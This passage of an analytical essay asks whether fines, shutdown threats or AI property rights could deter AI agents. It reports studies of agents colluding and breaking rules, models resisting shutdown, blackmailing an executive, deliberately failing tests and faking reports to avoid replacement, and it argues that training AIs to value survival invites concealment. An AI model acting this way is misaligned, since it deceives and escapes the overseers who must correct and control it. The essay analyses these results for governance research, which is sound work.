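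Replacing one of the two agents worked less well than wiping both memories. Without the reward, the pair no longer colluded because the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent, however, still accepted work without the log in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, collusion often came back. Within five rounds, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent were colluding, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of new agents. By contrast, the simple pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied mostly stopped colluding when paired with new partners.

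This persistence is a problem for deterrence, because an agent that keeps breaking a rule after the gain has gone is probably not comparing the gain with the expected loss, so increasing the loss may not help. A warning is also only a line or two of text, while the agent's context may contain many rounds in which it broke the rule and did well. A memory wipe removes those examples, but it corrects the agent rather than deterring it, and it also erases any record that the operator punished the agent.

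When Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, so that the agents could read the full logs, and then gave them faulty work to judge, they wrongly accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, so they weren't simply repeating themselves. They seem to have concluded that a summary was good enough when the full log was unavailable, which is a fairly sensible response to a rule that nobody can satisfy without rejecting good work. Agents that collude on prices, and so profit at a customer's expense, might respond differently when collusion is no longer rewarded. Cahyono also selected pairs that had already colluded within ten rounds, and agents that take longer to start may stop more easily.

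### Agents punishing one another

Experiments on people have found that members of a group contribute much more to a shared pot when they can fine each other. In the usual game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in the pot. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it returns 1.6 tokens to the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends the round 12 tokens richer than if they had also contributed everything. In a second stage, each player can spend a token to fine another player three tokens, so four fines would cancel the free rider's gain. Adding this stage raises contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to 15.

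In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Adding the punishment stage lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Changing what the prompt called the sanction (a punishment, a fee, a deduction or just points) made no consistent difference.

One reason is that the agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, so a selfish agent would have gained by contributing less. Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishments at low contributors, and its final contributions still fell slightly. Teo warns that the targeting changed a lot with the wording, and that his software counted any answer it couldn't read as no punishment.

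The prompts may matter even more. The contribution-stage prompts that Teo prints don't mention that other players can punish, so an agent may have learned of the punishment only from its lower earnings. The neutral version, which he used for the main comparison, also doesn't tell the agent to earn as many tokens as it can. An agent with no stated goal and no warning is a poor test of deterrence. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

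Sanctions have been more successful in other games, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary of earlier work. In one game, where agents choose how much to donate to each other over several generations, costly punishment helped a population running on one model to keep cooperating. In another, agents could choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Some models that answer without a reasoning step joined it and cooperated, while reasoning models often stayed out and free-rode on the others' contributions.

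### Which conditions did the penalties meet?

In all five main experiments, the agents could obey the rule or contribute, and no owner bore the penalty for them. The experiments differed more on the other conditions, especially whether the penalty worked against the agent's objective and whether the agent knew about the penalty.

| Penalty | Did it harm the agent's objective? | Did the agent know about it? | Chance of detection | Did conduct improve? |
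|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Influence (Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Study 3) | Not for Anchor, probably for the others | Yes | About 14% of crimes led to a sanction, or 31% with the signed record | Not for Anchor; the others committed fewer crimes with the record |
| Removal of harmful posts (Sakib and colleagues) | Yes | It knew the odds but not the size of the loss | 30% in the main experiment | Not after removals or at 50%; under pressure, less harm at 30% than at 20% |
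| Auditor note (Ozer and Nti) | Unclear, as the note named no sanction | It knew about the audit only | Certain, according to the note | In two of the five models that cheated |
| 10-point deduction (Cahyono) | Yes, but it often only cancelled the gain | Clearly only with the audit message | Certain | Sharply in one model of three, with the message |
| Fines from other players (Teo) | Unclear, as the prompt set no goal | Perhaps not | Depended on the other players | No |

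The penalties also differed in timing. The fines in the town and the deductions in the games took effect within the agent's horizon, while it still had turns left, but the human audit was due only after the task, which may have been beyond that horizon.

None of the penalties clearly met every condition. That weakens the case against deterrence, because an agent that ignores a fine smaller than its gain is behaving as the deterrence model predicts. Of these experiments, the meme experiment offers the strongest evidence against deterrence. Its agents were pursuing karma and lost some almost immediately when penalised, yet raising the stated odds of removal from 30% to 50% didn't reduce harmful choices. But the agents didn't know how much karma they would lose from a removal.

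The positive results have the opposite weakness, since the agents may have responded to the wording of the warning rather than the loss it described. The clearest declines, in GPT-6-Luna and Kimi K3, followed messages that drew attention to a rule or to someone checking compliance with it. Rerunning Cahyono's experiment with the audit message but no deduction would help to separate the two explanations. If collusion among the GPT-6-Luna agents still fell to about 19%, the 10-point penalty would have contributed nothing.

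## Should an AI be made to value its own continuation?

The agents in these experiments lost points, karma or tokens, which mattered to them only inside the game, if at all. A developer might do better by training an AI to value its own continuation, which every running system already has. Continuation here means that the AI keeps running, or at least still exists in a form that can run again. If an AI valued that enough, the threat of shutdown, deletion or replacement might deter it as prison deters people.

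### The case for a will to live

Lawyers and philosophers have mostly raised the idea as something that punishment would require and robots lack. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, observe that destroying a robot might look like the death penalty to a human onlooker, but would have no comparable effect on the robot unless somebody had given it "a will to live". In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, the philosopher Dennett (2019) describes asking his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thinks that robots, like Superman, are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Locking one up would barely inconvenience it unless engineers had installed an "artificial wanderlust" that it could neither ignore nor disable.

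Neither work recommends building such a machine, and Dennett would rather have tools with "no fear of death". But a developer could try to meet the condition they describe, and a penalty based on it would avoid several weaknesses of a fine. A running agent always has its continuation to lose, even if it has run out of money. An owner can pay a fine for an agent but can't be shut down in its place. A value on survival also has no end date, so a penalty that came after the task would still count. And a developer could give every system the same value on survival, which would avoid the problem Lemley and Casey raised of having to convert a fine into each system's own units.

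The regulator would still have to detect breaches, and the AI would still have to know about the threat. Dennett also points out that dismantling an AI doesn't kill it if somebody has kept the software. He compares this to people making weekly backups of themselves. Someone could then jump off a high bridge on Saturday for the thrill, because Friday's backup could go online on Sunday. The threat therefore depends on which copy counts as the one that survives.

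Legal scholars also disagree about whether punishing an AI would achieve anything. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a review of research on the public's desire to punish AI, describes deletion as a possible form of capital punishment, but one the public probably wouldn't accept as such. The review cites Abbott and Sarch, who grant that punishing an AI could express condemnation and discourage other developers from making similar products, but think the drawbacks outweigh these benefits. This deterrence acts on developers, so it doesn't require the AI to value its own continuation.

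### Survival as a means

An AI may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody has trained it to value survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, because they can't reach the goal once switched off. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, summarised the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contrasts self-preservation of this kind, as a means to a goal, with self-preservation as an end in itself.

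A robot that needs to survive only to fetch the coffee loses nothing by being shut down once it has delivered it, or if a second robot is ready to finish the job. A robot that values survival for its own sake loses as much after the delivery as before it, so a regulator who wanted shutdown to be a dependable threat would need the second kind of robot.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that Omohundro's argument proves less than its supporters suppose. An AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Ignoring an instruction to stop would serve some of those goals and damage others, so whether the AI resists depends on how it weighs them.

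Even where survival does matter, an AI may seek shutdown instead of avoiding it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies idealised learning agents, treating death as a state in which the agent receives zero reward for ever. These agents avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if their rewards are negative. Suppose such an agent normally receives a reward of 5 a week, and a regulator imposes a continuing fine that deducts 8 a week. Its weekly reward is now −3, so it would seek shutdown, where the reward is zero. A regulator that relied on both penalties could therefore weaken the threat of shutdown by fining too heavily.

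The same paper shows that an agent which survives a real risk of death becomes more confident that it is safe. An agent that got away with several breaches might likewise conclude that the regulator rarely shuts anything down. It would then be willing to breach the rules again for a smaller gain, although the true risk had not changed.

### What else the threat would encourage

Suppose a developer trains the accounting agent so that its continuation is worth 100, on the same scale as its other results. (Nobody can write such a number directly into a language model, so this is a simplification.) A false entry would gain the agent 10 and carries a 0.2 chance of shutdown. The expected loss is

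0.2 × 100 = 20

which exceeds the gain, so the threat deters the agent. But the agent could also spend 2 on making the entry harder to trace, which would cut the chance of shutdown to 0.05. The breach would then be worth

10 − 2 − 0.05 × 100 = 3

so it pays after all.

A large fine can encourage concealment too. But regulators fine an agent only for breaking a rule, whereas developers shut down AI systems for many reasons, most of them unrelated to misconduct. If the agent has broken no rule but faces a 30% chance of routine replacement by a newer model, its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. It would give up as much as 30 to prevent the replacement, three times what it could have gained from the false entry.

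An AI agent that values its own continuation might respond to the threat of shutdown by working harder, as a human employee would. It could also hide faults that count against it, exaggerate the weaknesses of a newer model that might replace it, or make the company's accounts impossible to run without it. The threat works because the agent wants to continue, but that also gives it a reason to resist the people who oversee it.

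Increasing that value doesn't solve the problem, because it strengthens the deterrent and the agent's incentive to prevent its replacement in the same proportion. The deterrent is p × V, where V is the value of continuation and p is the chance that a breach leads to shutdown. The agent would accept a loss of up to q × V to prevent replacement, where q is the chance of routine replacement. If the developer doubles V to 200, the concealed breach is worth 10 − 2 − 0.05 × 200 = −2, and the agent is honest again, but it would now accept a loss of up to 60 to avoid replacement.

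A regulator could try to deter resistance by punishing it with shutdown as well. This fails once the agent expects to be replaced whatever it does. If it values continuing at 100, an attempt to resist with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and failure leaves it no worse off because it would have been shut down anyway.

A more promising fix would be to train the agent to mind shutdown only when it is a punishment for a breach. The agent would then have no reason to resist routine replacement. But the concealed false entry would still be worth 3 to it. The agent would also value avoiding punishment rather than surviving, so the developer could attach the same penalty of 100 to being listed in a public register and leave the agent running.

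*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) rejects the proposal for similar reasons. A system with strong incentives to preserve itself might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority, and so "convert a delegation problem into an evasion problem". The paper accepts that deterrence could work if the surrounding system imposed sanctions reliably and gave the agent no new reasons to evade control, but calls this a demanding condition. Prisons satisfy a weaker version of this condition by using walls and guards, because prisoners want to escape. But a developer can choose whether to give an AI a motive to preserve itself, a choice legislators never had about people's desire for freedom.

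### Do existing models resist shutdown?

Some models resist shutdown even though nobody set out to make them value survival. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

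The law professor Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that most models in the study were more likely to resist when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, rather than in the user's message. The highest rate of resistance for any model was 97%.

Thorstad thinks the design of the test explains much of these results. The researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the 13 models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply with the shutdown request. Resistance also disappeared when the models were told that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued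 its survival should have resisted more after being told this.

Lynch and colleagues found more direct hostility in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave models a role at a fictional company and information that an executive planned to decommission them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Rules in the system prompt made blackmail less common but did not prevent it.

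Perez, who reports these figures, also warns that such dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs in real use. He cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misconduct it measured. But a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave worse. In Lynch and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

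The broadest study of newer models, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives lower rates. It contains 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy discovers a fault in its own checks on drug doses and will be deactivated if it files the necessary safety report. A regulator would face much the same situation if it relied on agents to report their own breaches.

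Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models and found self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 attempts. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same developer could differ greatly, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61% and Claude Opus 5.5 near the bottom. Their definition of self-preservation is broad, since it includes agents that protest and then comply. But in 70% of the cases the step the person needed never happened, and in 35% of them the agent promised to take the step and didn't.

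In 12 scenarios, the researchers varied what the agent stood to lose. When doing the right thing led to permanent deletion, self-preservation blocked the desired outcome in 24% of attempts. When it led only to a restricted mode in which the agent kept its configuration and data, the figure was 12%. The prospect of having its conduct reviewed made no significant difference. The agent faced the loss for obeying rather than for breaking a rule, so these scenarios don't test deterrence. But they do suggest that a regulator that threatened agents with deletion would get fewer honest reports from them.

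Agents that acted to preserve themselves cited their own fate in 37% of cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. When the threat was restriction instead of deletion, self-preservation citing the agent's own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all attempts, while self-preservation citing the task stayed at 12%. Zhang and colleagues accept that a stated reason may not be the real one, so they also built pairs of scenarios that kept the decision the same but changed who would lose out.

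In one comparison, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in a knowledge test 24% of the time when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and 5% of the time when it would not. In another, a coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of attempts, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents defended an ordinary software tool against a cost cut at least as often as they defended themselves. Some models therefore seem to give weight to their own fate, but much of what looks like self-preservation is concern for work or for other people.

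The effect of the threat also varied between models. Replacing deletion with restriction cut blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed them for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the highest overall rate. Test awareness doesn't seem to explain the results, since telling agents they were being evaluated lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. But a single model played all the simulated people, who said nothing more after handing over the decision, so nobody repeated the request when an agent stalled.

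There is less evidence on whether a threat of termination changes rule-breaking in general, and the results are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated covert misconduct, but only in one model with one prompt. In another study, telling agents they would be permanently terminated had no clear effect on how often they took a forbidden shortcut. The threat of shutdown also left cheating unchanged in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks.

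### AIs that don't mind being switched off

Many researchers want AI systems that don't resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the "shutdown problem" as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to make anyone press it or stop anyone from pressing it, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He has proved that an agent meeting some fairly ordinary conditions of rational choice will reliably try to stop people from pressing the button whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if nobody does.

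Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cared about people's wishes could prefer to keep running until somebody asked it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It would obey out of regard for the request, without needing to be threatened.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that uncertainty can give an AI a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person it works for, and a 0.2 chance that it would cost her 20. Going ahead without asking is worth

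0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If she knows which case is true and can switch the AI off, she will stop only the harmful plan. Leaving the switch alone is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

so the AI does better with a working switch. If she presses it, the AI has avoided a loss of 20 by its own measure. Threatening such an AI with shutdown might tell it something about what she wants, but it wouldn't threaten it with a loss.

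The AI leaves the switch alone only because it is uncertain what the plan is worth and trusts her judgement. If it were certain that the plan was worth 10, and expected her to switch it off by mistake one time in ten, leaving the switch alone would be worth 9 and disabling it would be worth 10.

Thornley's own solution, which doesn't rely on uncertainty, is to train an agent to have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. The agent could prefer filling 50 orders by Friday to filling 40, but it would have no preference between being shut down on Friday and running until December, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run longer.

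The threat of shutdown also could not deter such an agent. Suppose it gains from making the false entry. It reasons that it does better by making the entry whether it will be shut down on Friday or run until December, and it ignores the fact that the entry makes a Friday shutdown more likely. Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Jail could not deter someone who reasoned that, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money.

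Thorstad uses the comparison to show how the design reduces performance. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where they could press a button to make the game last longer. In Thorstad's example, the button extends a game from two steps to five and puts more coins within reach. An ordinary agent presses it, but one trained to be neutral about the game's length does so only about half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. A business might not want an agent that was equally neutral about finishing a month's work.

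A more radical design makes shutdown the AI's main goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, and Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) both develop this idea. The AI's surroundings prevent it from shutting itself down, so a weak system does useful work instead. A system capable enough to break through its restrictions would use that ability to switch itself off. Perez notes that the protection would last only if developers then stopped building stronger systems, an assumption Conitzer has to make.

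The sanction would reward this AI, giving it a reason to break rules in order to get shut down. Thornley's definition rules this out by requiring that the agent not try to get the button pressed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a different failure, in which an agent meant to shut down comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

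### Legal duties to keep AI stoppable

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The rule doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. None fully sets out how to coordinate a shutdown, what records to preserve or when the system may run again.

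Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm caused by AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed. For harms such as fraud and deepfakes, someone usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority. For physical harms and harms involving AI agents, the technical means to intervene were usually missing.

He argues that the law should require companies to keep the ability to stop an agent at several points, and should give public authorities emergency powers over the computing infrastructure. An instruction to allow shutdown is only one more input to the model, so the controls must be ones the model can't alter. Whatever the model outputs, people can revoke the passwords of the software that carries out its commands, or cut that software's connection.

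Training an AI to value survival would work against such duties, though Perez doesn't describe any law that forbids it. Strong outside controls may not make the proposal safe, even if an AI that can't escape shutdown has no reason to resist it, because people still have to know when to use the controls. Perez stresses that an AI can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. He cites a study in which AI agents facing dismissal from a financial job faked profit reports, destroyed the original data and denied it. In the accounting example, such tampering could cut the chance of shutdown for a false entry from 0.2 to 0.05, even if the company could guarantee that shutdown works.

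Accepting shutdown too easily also causes problems, so an AI that doesn't mind being stopped still needs to check who is stopping it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It promised the same for future models it uses heavily inside the company. Part of its reason was safety. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hoped that making retirement less final would give models less cause to resist it. It also mentioned that models might have interests that matter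 morally.

Anthropic's policy of preserving weights makes shutdown a smaller loss, which is the opposite of what the proposal for a will to live tries to do. Zhang and colleagues' results offer some support for Anthropic's approach, since agents blocked the desired outcome half as often when they faced restriction and kept their data. But the restricted agents could also keep running, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preserving the weights. The policy can reassure a model only if the model has read about it and treats stored weights as a form of survival.

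The commitment also limits what a regulator could threaten. If Anthropic keeps a copy of a model that breaks a rule, shutdown is more like an indefinite prison term than an execution. A court could order the company to delete the copy, but punishing misconduct this way would again give models a reason to hide it.

### The moral objection

*Synthesizing Methuselah* discusses whether designers should build a shut-off point into a future AI that would otherwise never age. One of its main concerns is that the designers would deliberately cause the death of a morally significant being. A developer who gave an AI a will to live so that others could threaten it with shutdown would raise the same concern, and would also have created the interest in living that shutdown harms.

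The objection is weaker if the value an AI places on survival is only a number that influences its choices, as in Nerantzi and Sartor's calculating machine. Such an AI could avoid shutdown without fear and without anything being bad for it. But the more closely a developer reproduced what makes prison frightening to people, the less safe it would be to assume that nothing was being harmed. Dennett would avoid the risk, since he thinks we need intelligent tools, and that tools should not have feelings people could hurt.

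Any harm from making AIs value their own continuation would fall mostly on AIs that had broken no rule. Developers regularly retire old models, and operators end instances whenever a task is finished. If each of these endings were a real loss to the AI, shutdowns imposed as punishment would be only a tiny share of the total. Keeping the weights might spare retired models most of that loss, but an AI confident that its weights would be kept would also have less to fear from a regulator.

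## Could an AI be given something to lose, and which AI would lose it?

A legislature could give an AI something to lose by letting it own property, without anyone training it to value survival. If the purchasing agent held its budget in its own name, a fine would take money it needs to fill orders. But the law would have to settle which AI owned the property, because a developer can copy, reset, rename or delete an AI system within minutes. A fine deters only if the loss falls on whatever made the decision.

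### Trade instead of threats

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose that advanced AIs, like companies, should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. They have in mind AIs that are at least as capable as people and have different goals, and they mainly want to prevent violent conflict between these AIs and people.

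Salib and Goldstein think current law makes such a conflict likely. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch the first AI off or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act against it. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

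In an example with invented payoffs, each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace. If one side attacks by surprise, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking scores more against both a peaceful opponent (5 instead of 3) and a hostile one (1 instead of 0), so both sides attack and get 1 point each.

Threatening the AI with extra sanctions adds little, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would help. Such a right makes the AI better off only by making people worse off, so the AI could not trust people to keep honouring it.

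Trade benefits both sides. People might promise an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it, but courts could enforce a great many small bargains. Suppose that trade adds 1 point a year to each side while the peace lasts. If each side expects T years of trade, peace is worth

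3 + T

which exceeds the 5 points from a surprise attack when T is more than 2.

An AI that expects its developer to replace it in six months would still do better by attacking. Trade also doesn't change the best choice for a side that expects to be attacked, since fighting back still brings it 1 point instead of nothing. In this simple version, trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace only if each already trusts the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still break out in many ways.

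They also think AIs must have these rights before the law can impose duties on them directly. An AI that keeps what it earns from its bargains has assets that a court can take.

### The algorithmic corporation

Salib and Goldstein later worked with the law professor Yonathan Arbel to design a type of company that would hold an AI's property, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it could own things, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but humans would own it and be legally required to disclose their ownership.

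The owners would give an AI manager a secret digital key. Every act of the company would need a certificate made with this key, and a bank or supplier could check the certificate against a public register in a fraction of a second. The manager could also issue limited permissions to other AIs. It might let one instance view the company's network settings without changing them, and let another spend up to $100.

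An A-corp could not avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job, as an ordinary company sometimes can, because the law would recognise no actor inside it. Anything done with a valid certificate would count as the A-corp's own act. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though a court could hold them personally liable if, for example, they had left the A-corp with too little money or used it to hide a fraud.

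The sanction works through the company's assets, which include money, stock, licences and above all computing power, since an AI can't run without it. If the purchasing agent managed an A-corp with enough money for 100 orders, a fine worth 40 orders would leave enough for only 60.

The agent cannot count on keeping the money, however, because the money ultimately belongs to the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose AI has goals of its own might take everything out as dividends and close the company. An owner could also top up the budget after a fine, so the agent would lose nothing. A legislature could forbid owners to refill a fined A-corp's budget, much as the clawback rule forbids companies to reimburse their executives, but regulators would struggle to tell a forbidden refill from an ordinary investment.

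### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects an AI's act to the human behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. They imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the home internet and brings in several other companies' AIs. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in this swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. Investigators find in the logs a build of the assistant that nobody admits to running, and some of the other AIs no longer exist. Until investigators can connect the act to a person, they can't assess whether that person was careless.

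"Thick" identity picks out an AI agent as a lasting unit with its own coherent goals, so that a sanction reaches the agent that acted. Arbel and colleagues explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't change Betty's behaviour.

Now suppose that both twins are satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, no matter which. Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and may hand Betty all her property so that no court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both for what either does. If their goals are separate, it should punish only the one who acted. Whom the law should punish therefore depends on what the twins want, which nobody can see from outside. A Brazilian court faced a similar problem in a paternity case. DNA testing could not establish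 which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

Two instances of a purchasing agent may run on identical weights whether their goals are separate or shared, so the weights don't show whether to treat them as one agent or two. If each tries to increase only the orders it fills itself, a fine on one is no loss to the other. If both try to increase the company's total orders, one can break the rules while the other holds the money, out of reach of a fine on the first.

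Arbel and colleagues see a hint about how models treat their copies in the results of Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiments. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that whether other copies survive affects how some models behave. But the effect was fairly small, and later tests by Rajamanoharan and Nanda point the other way.

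### Copies, resets and new names

People occasionally escape a bad record by moving abroad or changing their name, but they usually give up a great deal to do so, whereas an AI agent may give up almost nothing. Let c be what an agent loses by starting again under a new identity. If it can always start again, it never loses more than c from a sanction on its old identity, so the loss in the deterrence model is the smaller of L and c.

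Suppose a public record of a breach would cost the purchasing agent 50 orders, because suppliers would stop giving it credit, but a new name costs only as much as 2 orders. With a 0.3 chance of detection, the expected loss is

0.3 × 2 = 0.6 orders

while the breach gains 10. For the record to deter the breach, a new name would have to cost more than 33 orders. A regulator could charge that much, but the fee would also keep out honest newcomers.

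Fines have the same weakness if an agent that expects one can first transfer its budget to a copy, as Anna does with Betty. Courts can reverse transfers that people make to cheat their creditors, but they have to trace the transfers first, and an agent could make thousands in an afternoon.

An owner could also spread a business over many A-corps, none of them rich enough to pay a large fine. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a New York taxi owner had split his cabs among ten companies with two cabs each, and the court held that this did not by itself make him personally liable for an accident. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage such splitting, and point out that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries. Whether the cost would discourage splitting depends on how high a legislature sets it.

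Resetting an agent removes its knowledge of the sanction. If the operator clears the agent's notes after a fine, later instances will have a smaller budget but won't know why. An instance that ends before the fine is due will never learn of it, even without a reset. A reset can still improve conduct, as Cahyono's memory wipes showed.

Disqualification raises the question of identity most directly. A British court disqualifies a named human, who stays the same person throughout the ban. To disqualify the accounting agent, a court would have to choose what to bar.

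| What the court bars | What the ban would stop | How the work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every agent running on that exact file, including thousands that broke no rule | The developer retrains the model slightly and releases a new file |
| The instance | One running copy, which has probably ended already | The operator starts another |
| The named product | Anything the developer sells under that name | The developer renames it and leaves the weights alone |
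| The account or digital key | Whatever signs in with it, including an innocent replacement | The operator opens another account |
| The A-corp | Every AI acting through that company | The owner registers a new company |

A ban on the weights comes closest to targeting the disposition that produced the false entry, but the instructions or the agent's saved notes may have contributed just as much. It would also cover every other agent that runs on those weights, which is like disqualifying everyone who went to the same university as a dishonest director. A ban on the A-corp is a more promising deterrent, because the company may lose its licence, reputation and customers along with the right to do the work. However, that loss is still limited to c, because the owner can start again.

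### Would a market produce coherent AI companies?

Arbel and colleagues think that A-corps, rather than regulators, would work out which AIs share a goal, because an AI manager that gave the key to an AI with different goals could lose everything. In their example, an instance told to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another instance, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks to help run it. The first can let the second only look up taxi prices, then give it wider permissions as it proves reliable. If a manager trusts the wrong AI, the two will race to spend the company's money, and the company will fail. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the surviving A-corps will be those that behave like single agents with stable goals, and that these will respond to fines.

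They base this prediction on an analogy with ordinary firms, citing Joseph Schumpeter on how competition destroys businesses and Friedrich Hayek on how markets gather information. They offer no data on companies run by AIs. Badly organised human firms can last for decades when an owner or a government keeps them going, and an A-corp with a rich owner could too.

Competition also rewards profit, whether or not it is lawful. If a breach gains 10 orders and the expected fine is 8, an A-corp that breaks the rule will on average outgrow one that keeps it. Selection might make AI companies better at comparing fines with gains, but whether they obeyed the law would depend on how high regulators set the fines.

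The argument also depends on the manager caring about the company's future. The AI manager is a series of instances, and the one that makes a false entry in March may have ended by the time a fine arrives in May. Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers could train whole A-corps instead of individual models, rewarding the AIs according to how their company does. That could give each instance an objective that includes the company's later business. Training would then create the link between the AI and its property, and the market would at most reinforce it.

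### Deposits and reputations

To deter an agent from breaking a rule without creating a new kind of company, a legislature could require it to put down a deposit that it forfeits if it does. This would help with an agent that has spent most of its budget, because it can't spend the deposit. In the purchasing example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33 orders.

But if the regulator keeps the deposit until it finishes its checks in May, and the agent's objective counts only orders filled by the end of March, the refund comes too late to give the agent a reason to behave. Returning the deposit in early March would give it one, but would leave the regulator less time to find a breach. The agent must also be the one that loses the deposit. If the operator puts up the money and gets it back, the deposit deters the operator rather than the agent.

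The study of "honesty deposits" that Cahyono cites offers a little evidence for the idea, but the deposits were part of the experiment, so the agents didn't have to wait months for a regulator to act.

An agent can build a reputation without money up front. Arbel and colleagues expect a lasting A-corp to do so, because lenders and customers would want to know that it pays its debts. An agent whose objective depends on credit or repeat business would then lose something from a bad record, even though it feels no shame. The case for public naming is therefore stronger for such an agent than for today's agents, but naming works only if the record follows the agent and new names are expensive. A new agent has no reputation to lose, so a cautious customer would give it only small jobs at first.

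### Losing permissions by degrees

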